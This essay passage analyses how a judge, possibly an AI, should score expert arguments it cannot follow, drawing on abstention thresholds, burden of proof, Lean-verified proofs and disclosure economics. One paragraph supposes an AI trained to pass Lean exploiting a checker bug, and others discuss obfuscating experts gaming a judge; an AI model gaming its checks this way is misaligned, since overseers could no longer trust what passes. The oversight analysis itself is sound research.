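JEV's test answers did not depend on the threshold, but experts would adjust theirs to it. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a judge who announces when it will abstain and applicants who then decide whether to exaggerate. In the simplest case, true quality is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and anyone above 0 is qualified. Suppose exaggeration is hard enough that nobody will overstate their quality by more than 1. If the judge never abstains, everyone between −1 and 0 exaggerates and is accepted, so the judge misjudges 25% of applicants.

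If the judge instead accepts only applicants who appear to be at 1 or above, and abstains on those who appear to be between −1 and 1, no unqualified applicant can get in. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.3, the judge's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to get in, so here too some of the burden falls on people who deserved to pass. The option to abstain never hurts a judge that uses it optimally, since the judge could always choose not to abstain, but it barely reduces the loss when faking takes almost no effort.

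The judge can discourage fabrication by referring only some claims. Suppose it scores opaque claims at 0.70 but refers a random share *q* of them to a reliable referee and gives 0 to those that turn out wrong. An obfuscator then expects 0.70 × (1 − *q*) and stays out if that is below 0.55, which requires a *q* of about 22%. A judge that defers on the rest would need to refer 45%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation where one AI agent has to justify its actions to another. Random spot-checks of a few claims restrained the first agent about as well as full audits. In the worked example, though, spot-checks give the 42 no reason to explain, because an honest expert passes the check whether or not it explains.

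### When false acceptance costs more

Suppose the judge loses five points for a false acceptance and still loses one for a false rejection. The expected loss is now 5(1 − *P*) for accepting and *P* for rejecting, and these are equal at *P* = 5/6. Without a referee, the judge should accept only when *P* is above 0.83, up from 0.50 before. It should therefore reject opaque claims even when 70% of them are right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the everyday example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

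A referral is now worth up to min(*P*, 5(1 − *P*)). When *P* is 0.48, that is still 0.48, but when *P* is 0.70, it rises from 0.30 to 0.70. If a referral costs *c* = 0.2, the judge should still reject below 0.20, but the threshold for accepting without a referral rises from 0.80 to 1 − *c*/5 = 0.96.

Explanations matter much more here. If nobody explains and there is no referee, the judge rejects all 100 claims, including 70 that are right. If everyone who can explain does, the judge rejects only 28 right claims.

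The ratio of five to one comes from a well-known set of German loan data, where approving a customer who defaults costs 5, refusing one who would have repaid costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan points out that this accounting is inconsistent. A refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. If refusals cost 0 and a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1, the threshold is still 5/6, but the totals change, which matters when a judge adds up the costs of whole policies.

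An AI model can be given the same trade-off as an instruction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. A penalty of five points corresponds to *t* = 5/6. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a single model to answer or abstain based on whatever threshold is in the prompt. An AI judge could in principle be given its threshold the same way, though judging arguments is a different task from answering questions.

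### What breaks the result

Unlike the judge in the example, a real judge does not know what share of right claims are impossible to explain. *P* would be 0.32 if that share were 20%, and 0.65 if it were 80%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. A judge can estimate some of what it needs by planting arguments it knows to be false.

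Knowledge from one setting may not carry over to another. Elkan proves how to convert a probability when the proportion of right claims changes. If 90% of claims were right instead of 70%, the 0.48 would become 0.78. But the proof assumes that right claims and wrong claims each look the same as before. That assumption fails if a new scoring policy leads experts to stop explaining.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. An opaque claim at 0.48 is ambiguous, because the judge knows what mixture it comes from. If the judge has never met that kind of argument, however, it has no basis for any *P*, and a calculated 0.9 should not stop it from referring the claim.

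Obfuscators can also deliberately distort the estimate. On pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% on easy pairs. Li and colleagues found that a much stricter threshold of 0.99 would let the combined system match GPT-6 on these pairs, but it would have to refer 76% of them.

Honest experts can be wrong as well. Suppose 7 of the 28 who cannot explain are mistaken. If obfuscators lose nothing by fabricating, only 21 of the 58 opaque claims are right and *P* falls to 0.36. If they lose 0.55 by fabricating, the accurate score stays at 0.55, but only about 10 obfuscators can now enter before fabrication stops being worthwhile. A judge that sees 45% of opaque claims turn out wrong cannot tell how many of the experts were dishonest. A lower score also won't deter the mistaken experts, because they believe they are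 right.

The assumption I trust least is that wrong claims never have a simple explanation. The melting-ice argument for "rises" is easy to follow and wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave users of their protocol to supply the error rates of its checks, and those rates matter here. If a failed explanation scores 0 and an opaque claim 0.55, an obfuscator gains by faking a simple explanation only if the fake passes more than 55% of the time. If fakes always passed, obfuscators would use them until explained claims scored no higher than opaque ones. Nobody honest would then give up 0.4 to explain, and the judge would be back at 0.70.

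Stricter checking stops fake explanations but can also discourage honest experts from explaining. In the earlier example with five checks, a true claim passed only 77% of the time. At that rate, an honest expert who explains earns a net average of 0.37, less than the 0.55 for staying opaque. Scoring a failed explanation the same as an opaque argument would reduce the harm to honest experts, but then an obfuscator would risk nothing by trying a fake explanation first.

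## Abstaining, keeping the prior, and asking for a checkable version

Keeping the prior did poorly in the worked example because the judge ignored what it could have learned from the argument's opacity. The policy makes more sense when the judge finds nearly every argument convincing. Scott Alexander argued this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), after a friend in business complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. They could hear a valid argument and still not accept its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be a terrible thing to have. In a version reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, he reckoned that he could "argue circles around the average uneducated person" for false conclusions as well as true ones, so that person is safer ignoring him.

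Alexander had been in the same position when he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. Velikovsky's books convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks helped, because they were about as persuasive and contradicted one another. At most one of several incompatible theories can be right, so his feeling of being convinced was weak evidence for any of them. The name "epistemic learned helplessness" comes from experiments in which animals that could not escape electric shocks later stopped trying to, even when they could.

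Bayes' rule gives the exact condition under which he is right:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing case} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{convincing case} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a judge gives a surprising claim a 1% chance of being true before hearing any argument. If the judge would hear a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a convincing case raises that chance only to about 1.1%. If the judge would hear one for just 20% of false claims, it raises the chance to 4.6%. A judge who finds the case for false claims convincing almost as often as the case for true ones should therefore stay close to the prior.

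Such a judge also misses conclusions that are surprising and true. If the claim at 1% is right, no number of good arguments will get it much higher. But the ratio depends on the kind of argument as well as on the judge. Woit (2026) noted in *Various and Sundry* that in July 2026 an AI agent helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1939. The conjecture is that a simple condition on the derivatives of certain functions guarantees that they can be reversed. A reader can check a counterexample by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Someone who had seen decades of failed proofs could reasonably ignore another long argument about the conjecture, but the result of this calculation doesn't depend on how gullible the reader is.

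The policy also leaves open where the prior comes from. Alexander settled on what professors of archaeology believe, so his prior on ancient history was already a form of deference. Most people also judge arguments better in some subjects than in others. Someone who cannot tell a good argument about Bronze Age dates from a bad one may be very hard to fool about their own trade, and would lose a lot by ignoring arguments there.

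### Someone gains when nobody decides

If a judge keeps its prior or gives no verdict, the existing situation continues in the meantime, so whoever prefers that situation has in effect won.

Courts handle this through the burden of proof, which settles in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which had awarded benefits to miners with black lung disease and injured dockworkers when the evidence for and against them was equal. After the ruling, workers with evenly balanced evidence lost, though the same evidence would have won them benefits before.

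Some American courts have considered taking cases away from juries that cannot follow them. In 1980 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruling in an antitrust suit by American television makers against Japanese competitors, held that the constitutional right to a civil jury can give way when a case is too complex for a jury to decide rationally. The federal appeals court in San Francisco had rejected any such exception a year earlier, and the Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement.

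In the television case, the defendants wanted the jury removed and the plaintiffs wanted to keep it. If complexity can get a party the decision-maker it prefers, that party has a reason to make the case more complex. Replacing the jury with a trial judge may not help much either, since the judge may know no more economics than a juror.

The tobacco industry profited for decades from the public's indecision about whether smoking was dangerous. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, but the companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because cigarettes were already on sale and would stay on sale while the question seemed open. In January 1954 the companies ran a statement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. They then paid for studies of other possible causes of cancer and kept calling for more research. A 1969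 memo from one company, Brown & Williamson, contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

Some of the early doubt had a respectable argument behind it. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who also advised the industry, suggested that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to get cancer. But a good objection helped the companies just as much as a bad one, because either could keep the question open. American law on new medicines has the opposite default, since a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and works before selling it. Doubt there can prevent sales. Before abstaining, a judge should therefore find out what will happen if it abstains and which experts wanted that outcome.

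### What an expert earns when the judge abstains

Keeping the prior gives the expert a definite score, but abstaining leaves whoever pays or trains the expert to decide how to treat a missing score. Depending on that decision, abstaining can be the harshest of the four policies or one of the most generous.

Suppose a model in training gives 100 answers. Forty are clearly right and score 1, 20 are clearly wrong and score 0, and 40 are opaque. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each score with the average and make above-average answers more likely. If the judge keeps a prior of 0.70 for the opaque answers, the average is 0.68, so training makes opaque answers very slightly more likely. If the trainer counts an abstention as 0, the average is 0.40, and training discourages opaque answers as strongly as wrong ones.

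The trainer could also leave the opaque answers out. Training then neither encourages nor discourages them, which is the same as scoring them at 0.67, the average of the other 60. This implied score changes as the model improves, rising to 0.92 once 55 of the 60 are clearly right and 5 clearly wrong. The judge believes it is withholding judgement, but the opaque answers are now treated better than its 70% estimate justifies. Scoring them at 0.70 would put them below the new average of 0.83 across all the answers and slightly discourage them.

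Leaving answers out also lets the model avoid a score of 0 for a mistake by giving an answer the judge cannot follow. Withholding the reward until the expert produces something the judge can check prevents this, but honest experts who have nothing checkable to produce will never receive it.

### The Kepler conjecture

A judge who asks for a checkable version gives no score for now and tells the expert what would change that. In the worked example, this gives experts the same rewards as abstaining outright, so the 28 honest experts who cannot explain get nothing. The request helps them only if they can eventually meet it, as Thomas Hales did after 16 years.

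In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). According to *Plus* magazine, it consisted of 250 pages of ordinary argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who gave up after four years. Their chief, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could not certify it.

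In a letter quoted in a National Academies book, the editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". He thought a clearer manuscript might have led them to a definite answer, though nobody could know.

A score of 99% would satisfy most judges, and it is above every threshold in the worked example for accepting without a referral. But most mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to make it certain. They also had reason to be careful, because a journal had published a 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang in 1993 and other mathematicians soon found errors in it. The full proof by Hales and Ferguson appeared nearly eight years after they submitted it.

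Hales had meanwhile decided to bypass the referees. He announced a project to write the proof in a form that a proof assistant could check. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. An international team finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, ran all the checks.

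The team took care to keep the final claim readable. Density normally requires a theory of volume and limits, so they counted balls instead. Let *V* be the centres of a packing of balls of radius 1. The formal theorem states that for every such packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1,

$$\text{number of centres within distance } r \text{ of the origin} \;\le\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

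Dividing by *r*³ gives the density π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error that approaches zero as the container grows. A mathematician can check, without reading the proof, that this expresses Kepler's claim.

The team's formal proof differs from the manuscript that the referees could not fully check. Hales rebuilt the argument around a simpler way of dividing up space, which Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists errors in the original. The formal proof therefore established that the claim was true, but it did not settle whether the referees should have accepted the original manuscript.

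Few experts could spend 20 work-years meeting such a request, but AI has greatly reduced the work involved. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that using AI to turn written proofs into formal ones became practical this year. In September the AI company Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. In the worked example, experts explained even to the lenient judge once the effort of doing so fell below 0.30, and parts of mathematics may now be approaching that level.

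### The abc conjecture

An easier way to formalize an argument does not help if the argument is missing a step. Mathematicians have disagreed since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has such a gap.

Let *a* and *b* be whole numbers with no common factor, let *c* be their sum, and let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6 and *c* is larger than *d*. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than *d*. For any exponent above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such sums have *c* greater than *d* raised to that exponent.

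Mochizuki posted his claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in four papers that used a large theory of his own, and very few people could follow it. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that it was not yet a proof. She wrote that anyone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work out what it means. If the claimant doesn't meet this burden of proof, the default is fairly harmless, since the conjecture stays open.

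In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They reported that it broke down between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood him, and the journal of Mochizuki's own institute later published the papers. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never showed that many structures of the kind he needs exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to infer that they cannot exist. Joshi says his own work supplies them.

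A Japanese team called Project LANA has been trying to put the theory into Lean. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the team's July 2026 interim report, in which the team suspends judgement. Many of its members, who are specialists and have worked on the theory for years, cannot see how the corollary follows from the theorem. They do not know whether the proof has a gap or they have not understood it deeply enough, which is the same problem a non-expert judge faces.

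The attempt has at least narrowed the dispute. Scholze and Stix compared certain quantities around a loop and found that they match only after a correction so large that it ruins the argument. The LANA team agrees about the loop but thinks Mochizuki's argument does not go around it. According to passages of the report quoted under Woit's post, the argument relies instead on one compatibility condition, which is not obviously false but which the team cannot prove. Woit thinks this is the gap Scholze and Stix found, and that the journal's refereeing failed. The LANA position is more cautious, but either way an argument spread over four long papers now depends on a condition that one person could prove or refute.

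Mochizuki also wants a Lean version, mainly to communicate the theory. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he calls the theory's logic simple and says that mathematicians will not study the theory seriously until they are confident that it is right, but cannot become confident without studying it. He hopes that Lean code will break this vicious circle, but in April 2026 his own code covered only an outline of the disputed step and was not ready for release.

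Someone other than Mochizuki may settle the conjecture first. On 7 December 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model, along with a list of other famous problems. Raw Story reported in *The world will never be the same* (2026) that he had so far released only the formal statements, with every proof replaced by "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People who already believe the result are relying on his record. Even the finished proof would not show whether Mochizuki's argument works.

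### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge has a strong record because less than three weeks earlier he had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, then apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

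Nobody can read 17 million lines, so a human judge could not follow the argument. A day later, on 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Kepler referees had spent four years on a far shorter text without being able to certify it.

The communities first checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Finally, several programs, written by different developers in different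 programming languages, checked the proof.

Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks on the first day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code has 175,187 modules and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers could not handle a type of definition in the proof, and the log lists them as having declined, "not a rejection". Those programs abstained correctly, and a newer version of one then accepted the proof.

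### What the judge still has to trust

A machine-checked proof leaves the judge with much less to trust, but the judge still has to trust that the formal statement means what people think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

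This mistake is easy to spot in one line but much harder to spot in a long chain of definitions. The company Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the proof's final statement means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most exotic groups on the list.

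The code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a judge who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily give the whole paper the score that the corollary deserves.

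The checker can be wrong too. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof. An AI trained to get proofs past Lean might exploit such a bug, which would be judge hacking against a program. That is why the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof if set theory is sound. They also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that cannot execute code, in case the original contained something malicious.

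A layperson is unlikely to do any of this personally, because Sutherland estimates that even the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. The layperson must still rely on dozens of people who ran the same mechanical test, any of whom could have reported a failure. Their word is far easier to trust than one expert's assurance that a long argument is sound.

None of this makes the argument easier to follow. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematics is mainly about understanding rather than answers. A judge that only has to score the claim can give the Riemann hypothesis a 1 without understanding the argument, but a journal that wants to publish an explanation still has to request it.

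### Where no checkable version exists

Outside mathematics and code, most arguments depend on premises that no proof assistant can check. For example, an ice cube of mass *m* floating in water of density *ρ* displaces a volume *m*/*ρ* and melts into the same volume, so the water level stays the same. Lean could verify that easily. But if an air bubble in the ice adds a weight equivalent to a mass *k*, the floating ice displaces (*m* + *k*)/*ρ*, and the level falls when the air escapes. neorich reached that conclusion on the physics forum, and Lean would verify it too. The two sides disagree about whether air at ordinary pressure adds any weight that counts, and settling that requires knowledge of how air behaves.

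Formalizing the two arguments would still have helped neorich find the fault, because the formal versions differ only in *k*.

Harder questions can't be reduced to one letter. The plaintiffs in *Daubert* said that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. To judge that claim, a court has to decide how much to trust each study, whether results from animals apply to people, and how to weigh studies that disagree. Scientists have no agreed rules for this that a program could apply. Forecasts and disputes about what a statute means have the same difficulty.

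Code is somewhere in between. A working demonstration can show that a flaw is real, as with the reports to curl. The claim that a program has no flaws is much harder to check, because somebody first has to write down everything the program should and should not do, and that description can be incomplete, just as a theorem can be misstated.

A judge can still ask for the parts that can be checked, such as the calculation, the data or the passage a quotation comes from. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check, and cross-examination may expose some of the premises that remain unchecked. But the expert usually chooses which parts to make checkable, and an obfuscating expert will choose the sound ones. If nine steps of an argument come with verified calculations and the tenth is only asserted, the judge should ask about the tenth before raising the argument's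 score on the strength of the other nine.

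## Penalizing opacity

If the expert never gives a useful answer about the tenth step, the judge can count that against the claim. Economists worked out when this penalty makes sense in a simpler setting, where sellers know their products' quality and decide whether to reveal it.

### Why silence becomes bad news

Suppose ten sellers each have one product, with qualities from 1 to 10. Each seller can prove the product's quality for free or stay silent, but cannot lie, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, they pay 5.5, so the sellers at 6 to 10 do better by proving their quality. The remaining products average 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove theirs too. The average then falls to 2, which leads the seller at 3 to do the same, and then to 1.5, which leads the seller at 2 to follow. Only the seller with the worst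 product gains nothing from proving its quality, so buyers are right to assume the worst about a silent seller. Economists call this process unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, and Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The salesman could always reveal everything, so will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would:

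$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{all the data}] \;\le\; E[\text{quality} \mid \text{the report}]$$

A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses reports will estimate the product's value correctly on average, across all the data the salesman might have. The buyer's estimate is never lower than the full data would support, so if it were ever higher, the average would be too high. The estimate must therefore match the full data in every case, and the buyer learns everything relevant.

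The buyer does this by assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The model also has an outcome in which the salesman says nothing useful and the buyer ignores him, much like a judge who always keeps its prior. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore a precise report.

The same reasoning applies to complexity. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) considers firms that must reveal the facts but can choose how to present them. If consumers are suspicious enough of complicated disclosures, firms with good products will write simply to avoid being mistaken for firms with bad ones, and only the worst firms will keep their disclosures complicated. Likewise, if a judge assumed the worst about opaque arguments, an expert with a sound argument would make it clear.

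Unraveling depends on explanations being easy to give. If proving quality costs a seller 2 points, the process stops with the sellers at 1 to 5 silent. Buyers pay 3 for silence, and the seller at 5 would also net 3 after paying for proof. Silence is still evidence of low quality, but no longer of the lowest quality. Unraveling also stops early if some people have nothing to show, like the 28 honest experts in the worked example.

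Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say three out of ten. The salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those, not that they are terrible. A judge who allows an expert only a short statement should be similarly lenient about what the expert left out.

### Experiments with complicated and vague reports

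Unraveling also requires judges to be suspicious enough, and Jin and colleagues tested whether people are. They brought 294 people to a laboratory at Harvard Business School to play 30 rounds of a game. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 10. The other, the receiver, had to guess the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher it was. The sender could not lie but could present the number as a sum of up to 20 positive and negative numbers, so a 2 could appear as 7, −9 and 4. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess.

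If receivers had been suspicious enough, every sender with a number above 1 would have shown it plainly. Instead, senders used sums of more than five numbers over half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, over 72% of senders used sums of at least 15 numbers, and when it was 9 or 10, over 72% used five or fewer. Hiding low numbers helped senders, because receivers guessed too high, averaging 2.2 when the number was 1 and 2.9 when it was 2.

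Everyone played both roles and saw the true number after each round, yet receivers still guessed too high in the second half of the game. In an earlier experiment by the same team, senders could stay silent but could not complicate their reports, and repeated feedback brought people close to full unraveling.

Most receivers knew that a long sum suggested a low secret number. Asked afterwards, they put the average secret number behind sums of 16 to 20 numbers at 2.5, lower than the true average of 3.6. But during the game they had guessed 4.2 on average for the same sums. Only 12.6% of people overestimated how high the hidden numbers were in general. Overconfidence about arithmetic was more common. Of the 160 people who took a test with four long sums, 33.8% overestimated how many they had got right. Senders with a 7 rarely hide it, so a receiver who hurriedly adds up a long sum and gets 7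 should suspect a mistake, but an overconfident receiver guesses 7.

Knowing the odds may not correct this. The team gave 70 people more sums with the same mix of answers as in the game, and told them the mix. They still overestimated a 1 by 0.95 and a 2 by 0.82, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game. The group was too small to show whether the improvement was real.

A judge that tries to be skeptical of opaque arguments could make the same mistake if it partly follows an argument and trusts that partial understanding. It would be safer to penalize an argument whenever the judge fails a test of understanding, such as restating it, whether or not the judge feels lost. The comparison with this game is loose, though, because anyone with enough time can add up 20 numbers, and the game's complexity never conveyed anything useful.

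Experts can also hide bad news by being vague. A college that ranks tenth will probably call itself a "top 10 college". *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studied this with 158 people in Munich over 15 rounds. Senders had a number from 0 to 5 and again wanted high guesses. In half of the groups, senders could report any range that contained the number, or say nothing. In the others, they could report only the exact number or say nothing.

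A suspicious receiver who hears "between 2 and 5" guesses 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5. The researchers classed 43% of receivers as naive, and senders took advantage. When senders had a 2, 3 or 4 and could use ranges, they most often reported a range from their own number up to 5.

Requiring exact numbers made the reports clearer but rarer. Senders reported something 75% of the time when they could use ranges but 51.5% of the time when they could not, and almost everyone with a 0 or 1 said nothing. Naive receivers' average error still fell by about 0.25, while other receivers' error grew by about 0.14, an increase that could be chance. Across all receivers, the error fell by 0.06, which is not statistically reliable. It fell by a more reliable 0.16 in the 70% of rounds where senders played as the theory predicts,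 but Deversi and colleagues thought of that restriction only after the full data showed no clear effect.

A judge who forbids vague answers should expect some experts to stop answering, and needs to be as suspicious of their silence as of their vagueness. The ban can also mislead the judge about honest experts. Deversi and colleagues point out that people are sometimes vague because they are unsure, and that an exact number from them would make listeners too confident.

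### When complexity is good news

In the adding game, the simple report gave receivers all the information. A technical argument may lose information when an expert simplifies it, in which case the best experts may have a reason to keep it complicated.

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found signs of this in American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. They sorted the reports into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complicated reports than those in between. The differences are small, with all ten averages between about 19.5 and 19.7 on the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a text requires.

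Their model explains the pattern by dividing investors into those who understand technical material and those who don't. A manager can write simply, add technical detail that informs the first group, or add technical padding that informs hardly anyone. If the development of a new technology is going extremely well, for example, the manager gives the full technical account, because the investors who understand it will see how good the news is. If it is going badly, the manager pads the report to soften the reaction. Managers with middling news write simply.

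In the model, a complicated report can raise the share price on average while a simple one lowers it. A judge who marked down every complicated report would then penalize the best companies along with the worst. But if a simple version would lose little information, the model also allows an outcome in which complicated reports lower the price. A judge should therefore try to find out how much information an argument would lose if the expert simplified it.

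The model also assumes that some investors can tell detail from padding. A lone non-expert judge has no such help, so padding is safer for the expert than it would be in the stock market.

Aghamolla and Smith quote the investor Warren Buffett, who gave three possible reasons in 1998 for his trouble understanding company filings. He might lack the technical knowledge, the writer might not understand the subject, or a less scrupulous company might not want him to understand. He could not be sure from the filing alone which reason applied.

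### Penalties in court

Courts often avoid that question by asking whether the writer could have been clearer, whatever the motive. American federal rules require a lawsuit to begin with "a short and plain statement of the claim". If the complaint is so vague or ambiguous that the defendant cannot reasonably prepare a response, the defendant can ask the judge to order a clearer one. If the plaintiff does not comply within 14 days, or whatever time the judge sets, the judge may strike the complaint.

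The federal appeals court in Atlanta has long objected to "shotgun pleadings", complaints that don't let the defendant tell which facts support which claims, but it requires trial judges to give a plaintiff with a lawyer one chance to rewrite such a complaint before dismissing it for good. Courts read complaints more generously when the plaintiff has no lawyer, since that plaintiff may be unable to write a better one.

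Contract law has a similar penalty. When a term has two reasonable meanings, a court can choose the one that is worse for whoever wrote it. American courts do this most often with insurance policies, because the insurer writes the policy and the customer usually cannot change it. In 2019 the Supreme Court described the rule as a last resort for when a court cannot work out what the parties intended.

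Both penalties make sense because the writer can easily avoid them. An insurer knows which meaning it intends and can add a sentence to say so. The court does not need to prove that the insurer meant to deceive anyone, and an honest insurer can protect itself by writing clearly. A physicist who cannot explain why a slinky behaves oddly cannot fix the problem by adding a sentence, so a penalty would lower the physicist's score without making the argument clearer.

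The penalty does not always produce clearer writing, even where clearer writing is possible. The legal scholar Michelle Boardman argued in 2006 that insurers often keep ambiguous terms that courts have already interpreted, because they know how a court will read those terms and new wording would bring new uncertainty. The customer, who hasn't read the court decisions, still can't understand the policy.

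### What the penalty costs honest experts

A skilled pediatrician may see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention, without being able to turn that impression into a clear argument. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, uses this example to argue that demands for public reasons can damage expertise. Many of an expert's real reasons make sense only to people with the training. If others insist on reasons they can follow, they put pressure on the expert to give different ones.

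Nguyen describes three ways experts may respond. The mildest is deception, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned about in 2002. For example, a doctor acts on trained instinct and then records a reason that fits the official criteria. Under stricter oversight, experts may limit themselves to actions they can justify publicly. In the most damaging case, they start to base their decisions on the public reasons.

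Nguyen illustrates the last two responses with the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds the arts in the United States. Critics in Congress accused the agency of mishandling money because the plays it supported had done poorly at the box office. The agency could have responded by ruling out plays with no audience and choosing the best of the rest on artistic grounds. Or it could have started choosing plays for their ticket sales, and would then have made little use of its knowledge of theatre.

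Nguyen ranks deception as the mildest response because the doctor still gives the patient the treatment they think best. But it may be the worst response for a judge who scores arguments, because the judge raises the score for a clear reason that played no part in reaching the conclusion. Even if the judge checks that reason, they may learn nothing about whether the conclusion is right.

The worked example leaves out this kind of harm because its honest experts make the same claims whatever the judge does. If a low score for opacity leads the 28 to replace true claims they cannot defend with safer ones, the judge will never learn of the claims they dropped.

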